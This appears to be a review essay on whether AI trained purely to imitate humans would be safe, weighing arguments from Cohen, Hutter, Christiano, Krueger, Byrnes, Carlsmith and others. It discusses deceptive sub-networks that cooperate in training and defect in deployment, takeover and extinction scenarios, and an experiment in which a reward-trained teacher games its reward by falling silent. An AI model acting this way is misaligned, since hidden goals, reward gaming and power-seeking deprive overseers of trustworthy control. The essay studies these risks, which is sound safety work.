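A model that sends a threatening email is doing something people have done, but no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Cohen and Hutter therefore argue that a system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human. An advanced system that learns to imitate humans will probably imitate them well, so they conclude that it probably won't seize control and let humanity die out.

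In familiar situations, the mathematics of copying supports them. If the demonstrator never causes a certain event, each episode that contains it adds its whole probability under the learner's policy to the squared Hellinger distance between learner and demonstrator. The learner's chance of causing the event, $Q(\text{event})$, therefore cannot exceed that distance, and Foster and colleagues' bound on the distance gives

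$$Q(\text{event})\;\le\;\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With the 16 rules based on standing, about 1,200 recorded matches are enough to keep the risk below 1% with 95% confidence, and about 12 million are enough to keep it below one in a million. These numbers don't depend on the length of the match, so compounding error is not the main threat to Cohen and Hutter's argument. But the bound covers only the environment that produced the recordings, and nobody has recorded a person who was able to take over the world. Their argument therefore depends on how the learner behaves after world-caused shift.

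In *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 forum post, Michael Cohen suggested how copying ordinary people could produce a powerful AI system. Designers would put a group of happy, cooperative people in a house with a computer, show them things and record what they typed. They would train a system to copy the group, then run many copies much faster than people can think. Cohen asked whether enough of these copies could prevent anyone from building a more dangerous kind of AI.

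### Could part of the copy take over?

Cohen and Hutter also rebut six arguments that imitators could cause extinction. In most of them, part of the imitator takes control of the rest for its own ends.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. The best plan this ability finds for reaching its goal might be to gain control over humans. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine only produces a plan. If the system imitates someone working out how to get computers made, the routine may list emails to suppliers, but listing them does not send them. Predicting a person also requires only the fairly lazy planning that people do. This dispute is about what happens inside the imitator, so it does not depend on compounding error or world-caused shift.

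Another argument comes from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator of human text starts treating its own recent words as the opening of a story about an AI system that takes over the world, and continues it. The shift is learner-caused if the system's own words began the story and world-caused if a user's words did. Cohen and Hutter reply that the system would be imitating a human author, and no author knows how to take over the world. An author can write that the villain succeeds but can't supply a plan that would work. This reply is convincing about extinction but not about lesser harms. Any competent thriller writer can write an effective blackmail letter, and Kutasov and colleagues suspect that patterns from fiction contributed to Claude's misconduct.

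An imitator might also resemble the player who cooperates only while observed. In a scenario that Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, part of a neural network has a goal of its own. That part helps imitate the demonstrator during training so that training won't change it, then pursues its goal once the system is in use. The objection depends on a world-caused shift, the move from training to use.

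Cohen and Hutter doubt this for two reasons. First, nothing in training requires such a part to consider what happens after the next adjustment to the network's weights. Second, during training it would only have to approve the imitation that another part produces. They write that a rock could do that, so training would tend to replace the schemer with something simpler or put its weights to better use. They acknowledge that the second reason is not decisive, because it depends on the network's design. Both reasons apply only to systems that learn purely by imitation, whereas developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning as well.

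### When the learner can't match the demonstrator

Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced imitator to imitate well. In *Against mimicry* (2016), Paul Christiano considers what happens when it can't. He doesn't think imitation can guarantee a system that "never does anything you wouldn't do", though he sees the appeal of one, since it would rule out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand.

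In his example, a person stacking blocks succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to knock them over every time, because the person sometimes does that but never stacks blocks slowly. The logarithmic loss used in behavioural cloning has the same fault. Slow stacking never appears in the recordings, so any probability the robot gives it leaves less for the actions that do appear. Similarly, a learner that could not match a considerate person's comforting words might copy their occasional awkward silences instead.

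The robot fails because no policy available to it matches the person's, a problem called lack of realizability. It fails in exactly the situation the person demonstrated, so this objection depends on neither compounding error nor distribution shift caused by the world.

Cohen replied in 2019 that a good predictor will learn to do as much of what the person does as it can. He thought that asking it to complete the task another way amounted to wishing for a different, more capable kind of AI system that was also safe. His reply seems fair for stacking blocks, but it is less satisfying for kindness, because a learner that can't do what the demonstrator did should look for the next kindest action, even if the demonstrator never took it.

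Christiano's own fix, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is to have the person demonstrate the task in a way the machine can copy. He describes a game between a human, Hugh; an AI learner, Arthur; and an AI judge, Eva. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva guesses whose work is whose. Hugh has to complete the task but otherwise tries to make his work look like Arthur's, while Arthur only tries to make his work look like Hugh's. In the block-stacking example, Hugh would learn to stack slowly, and Arthur could then succeed by copying him.

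The game does not reward Arthur for its effects on the world. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, she will attribute it to Arthur, because Hugh would be very unlikely to take it. Arthur therefore learns to avoid such actions.

The method can teach only what Hugh and Arthur can both do in a way that looks the same to Eva. If Hugh could move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, Arthur couldn't learn to move at all. Hugh also has to understand what lets Eva tell him apart from Arthur. Cohen thought the method no better than plain imitation, and perhaps worse. The method still has some appeal for teaching kindness, because a person who would normally put an arm round a grieving friend could demonstrate comforting words instead.

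A copy can also be inaccurate because accuracy is hard to achieve. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, argued in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* that a copy accurate enough to be as safe as a person is harder to build than a merely capable AI system and needs more data about people. A system that learns from rewards can be dangerous with only a rough model of what people value, so someone might build one before anyone had built a safe copy. This argument doesn't depend on either kind of shift.

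Cohen replied that a moderately inaccurate copy of a person need not be dangerous, since a copy that showed no regard for human life would be wildly inaccurate. But this assumes that a small error in familiar situations stays small in new ones. In the repeated game, even rules that fitted the recordings perfectly could fail with a new partner.

### Copying the planning as well as the decisions

A learner that predicts someone's decisions well may have to reproduce the planning behind them. David Krueger warned in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that the learner might get that planning slightly wrong. A person may plan only so far ahead and want only so much of anything. The learner might infer a similar planner without these limits, perhaps because such a planner is simpler to describe. That planner would have reason to gather power, whatever its goal. Krueger was unsure how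 serious this problem was. He noted that mistakes in copying might be fairly harmless and that designers could choose models that are unlikely to plan.

Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has to account for all its data, and most of the data show people planning in a recognisably human way. The learner would need a more complicated theory to treat them as perfect planners in a few special contexts. Cohen had argued more sharply in 2019 that a person with superhuman planning ability and unlimited ambition would have tried to take over the world. The recorded people did not, so the data immediately rule out the theory that they were planners of this kind.

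Krueger called this a very good argument, but he was thinking of a neural network instead of an ideal statistician. A network might first learn "planning" as a general explanation of the data and learn the human limits only later, and it could be dangerous in between. In plain behavioural cloning, however, the learner doesn't act while it is learning, so this period matters only if developers stop training too early or let the learner act during training, as DAgger does.

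How much the data rule out also depends on the opportunities people had. Nine recorded rounds of cooperation can't rule out a player who betrays its partner in the tenth. Hardly any recorded person has had a realistic chance of taking over the world, so the data likewise can't rule out a planner that cooperates until it gets one. Krueger's objection therefore depends mainly on world-caused shift, in the form of a new opportunity. Still, a ruthless planner would probably reveal itself in smaller choices, such as how it treats people who can't retaliate.

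### A good person in a bad situation

Even a perfect copy would inherit the role model's failings. Dai shared another commenter's concern that humans, and therefore copies of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Someone who is kind to friends and colleagues may become cruel when nobody can hold them to account. The recordings would not show this, and the role model might not know it.

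This objection depends entirely on world-caused shift. The learner does exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it makes no copying error. More recordings or better algorithms would only make the copy more faithful, and the demonstrator would fail the test too.

Running many fast copies creates a further problem, even in ordinary situations. Suppose a good person would commit a serious betrayal about once in 1,000 years of normal life, so most such people never do. A thousand copies, each running 100 times as fast as a person, would live 100,000 years in one calendar year and commit about 100 betrayals. If all the copies met the same temptation at once, they might all give in.

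In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen answered that the operators would stay in control. They could give the copies good incentives and tasks that people can do. A copy would then have to be very unlike a human to organise a rebellion against everyone's interests. This argument holds as long as the operators can keep the copies' lives fairly normal. But Cohen also hoped that the copies would prevent others from building dangerous AI, and that job could give them the kind of unusual power that worries Dai.

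### Learning after the copying stops

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes that systems that imitate humans are not ruthless by default, because the humans they imitate are not. He thinks language models get nearly all their abilities this way. But he doesn't expect imitation to lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he thinks requires a system that chooses actions for their results. Such a system, he argues, tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

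Byrnes imagines putting millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To develop new sciences as humanity did, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes expects that errors would compound until the whole system went badly wrong. If they kept whatever worked, they would be learning from results, which would gradually dilute what they had copied from people. This is the only argument here that relies directly on compounding error, although the errors build up over generations of ideas rather than over the steps of one episode.

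Byrnes made a related point in an online exchange with Cole Wyeth, a researcher whose safety plan relied on pure imitation probably being safe. Byrnes argued that imitation can capture a snapshot of a person but not how that person learns over weeks and months. Wyeth replied that humans learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a human should learn too.

To test this idea, Byrnes proposed a thought experiment with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. Suppose a neural network is trained on how AlphaZero improves at chess from a beginner's level to a rating of 2,500, about that of a grandmaster. Byrnes was confident that the network could not then continue improving to 3,500, far above any human, without any change to its weights. Wyeth agreed about present methods but thought that future imitators could do it if they practised about as many games as AlphaZero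 had.

A designer could instead add a separate method of learning to the finished copy. Byrnes pointed out that the safety argument for pure imitation would then no longer apply. He used the example of Pac-Man, a game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Suppose a program copies people who were all very nice to the ghosts, then continues to learn by reinforcement, with the game score as its reward. Being nice earns no points, so Byrnes expects the program to stop doing it very quickly, even if the original copy was perfect.

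In the Pac-Man argument, the policy changes while the ghosts and the maze stay the same, so the argument doesn't depend on compounding error or on shift caused by the world. It is a thought experiment, but it fits Tennant and colleagues' finding that a model rewarded for its own points learned to defect. It is also consistent with De la Fuente and Conmy's results, in which models lost much of their good conduct during later training, even though that training didn't reward misconduct.

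Wyeth answered that he meant a different system, one that learned only by imitation and so learned new things *as humans learn them*. Byrnes doubted that this was practical. He argued that a system has to run a learning process to find out what it produces after millions of steps, and that the system is then no longer just imitating. Wyeth saw no reason in principle why an imitator could not learn to run such a process itself.

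If Wyeth is right, the copy's kindness would change only as the person's would have changed. That would answer the Pac-Man example but bring back the problem of whether the role model is reliable. Wyeth noted that nobody knows what a faithful copy of a person should do after 1,000 years, because no human has lived that long.

A commenter on Byrnes's article argued that humans learn from results without becoming ruthless because social instincts restrain them. If imitation passes on something like those instincts, a system might keep them while it learns from results. Byrnes replied that their influence would fade as the system kept learning. How quickly it would fade is an empirical question and probably depends on what the later training rewards.

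Continual learning would also make kindness harder to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that today's evaluators test a fixed model that does not learn from its users after deployment. A system that kept learning could pass a test of kindness and later become less kind.

### Keeping a reward-seeker close to the copy

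Developers who penalise a reward-trained model for departing from what it copied compare it with a *base policy*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The standard measure of departure is the *KL divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_{a}\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy, $\beta$ is the base policy and $a$ is a whole sequence of actions. The penalty is infinite if the new policy sometimes does what the base policy never would. This would be reassuring if the base policy were a trustworthy person. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues show that it is much less reassuring if the base policy is only a prediction of that person.

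A sensible predictor can't rule out much in a situation it has never seen. Suppose the payoff for betrayal rises from 4 points to 40, and the predictor assigns a 0.1% chance to the demonstrator now defecting in every round. Let $w$ be this chance and $\pi$ the policy of constant defection. The predictor $\beta$ gives every sequence at least $w$ times the probability that $\pi$ gives it, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$ is at most $\ln(1/w) = \ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9, however long the match lasts. If the predictor otherwise expects steady cooperation, the whole penalty comes from the first defection, because after that the predictor also expects defection. The penalty is the same even if the real demonstrator would never have defected.

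Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor that favours simple explanations must give non-negligible probability to the hypothesis that the demonstrator will act normally until some simple, unprecedented event occurs, and then pursue an agent's reward as effectively as possible. The agent can act on this hypothesis while diverging from the predictor by only a limited amount, which depends mainly on how hard it is to describe the event and the goal. The demonstrator's good character does not increase that amount. More recordings help extremely slowly, because there is always some fairly simple event that has not yet happened.

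The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, to play a student. A second agent played the teacher and learned from rewards, which were higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. A fixed KL budget for each conversation limited how far the teacher could move from its base policy, the original Mixtral. With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Switching to silence used a lot of KL, but staying silent used very little. With a budget of 10, the teacher used almost all of it to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

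A budget of 10 seems strict, because $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would show a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who had written "I didn't want to bother you." When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching above the budget-10 teacher's 85% of the time and above the budget-20 teacher's 89% of the time. The experiment did not test another step in the theory, the claim that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple.

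The theorem depends on an unprecedented event in the world to cause the distribution shift. In the experiment, the teacher created the unusual history by falling silent, and the base model then predicted more silence. This resembles compounding error, except that training had pushed the teacher towards it. In theory, using the cautious imitator as the base policy would avoid the problem, but nobody yet has a practical version for language models.

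### Is kindness a likely result of training?

People who disagree about imitation often disagree about how easily kindness arises. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Nate Soares, a researcher who is very pessimistic about advanced AI, argues against the idea that a young mind may naturally become compassionate in training because it has to get along with other agents or because its designers want it to be friendly. He thinks other traits could have served the same purpose for our ancestors, and that the details of their circumstances gave human kindness its particular form.

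The repeated game partly supports him, because players with quite different motives can all earn the rewards of cooperation. Copying has an advantage here because the recordings show kind actions themselves and, if they include speech or writing, often the reasons for them. But a learner can still copy the actions without acquiring the motive.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is more hopeful. Natural selection could not give early humans a direct motive to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. Language models learn human concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early, from pretraining text. Carlsmith thinks that understanding honesty makes it more likely to become one of a model's motives, though understanding alone does not make a model honest. He also argues that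 anyone who treats misconduct in unfamiliar situations as a sign that alignment is hard should treat good conduct there as a sign that it is easier. Experiments on Claude have found both good conduct and misconduct in such situations.

Carlsmith thinks that AI motives will probably remain strange in important ways, but that a safe system may not need human-like ones. If a system pursues a long-term vision of the future with enormous power, a small flaw in that vision could be disastrous. A system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power has more room for error, because it only needs to refuse whenever a real opportunity arises. Carlsmith compares such a system to an image classifier that makes some mistakes no human would but is still reliable enough to use. A designer who accepted this argument could settle for a learner that refuses what a good person would refuse, even if its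 reasons were different.

The disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith depends on world-caused shift, since both ask how motives formed in training will work in situations that training did not include. Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make behaviour there harder to predict, and that a system might find a route to power that its refusals don't cover. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on refusals from AI systems smarter than humans. If people must do this with early systems, he wants them to move quickly to a different arrangement.
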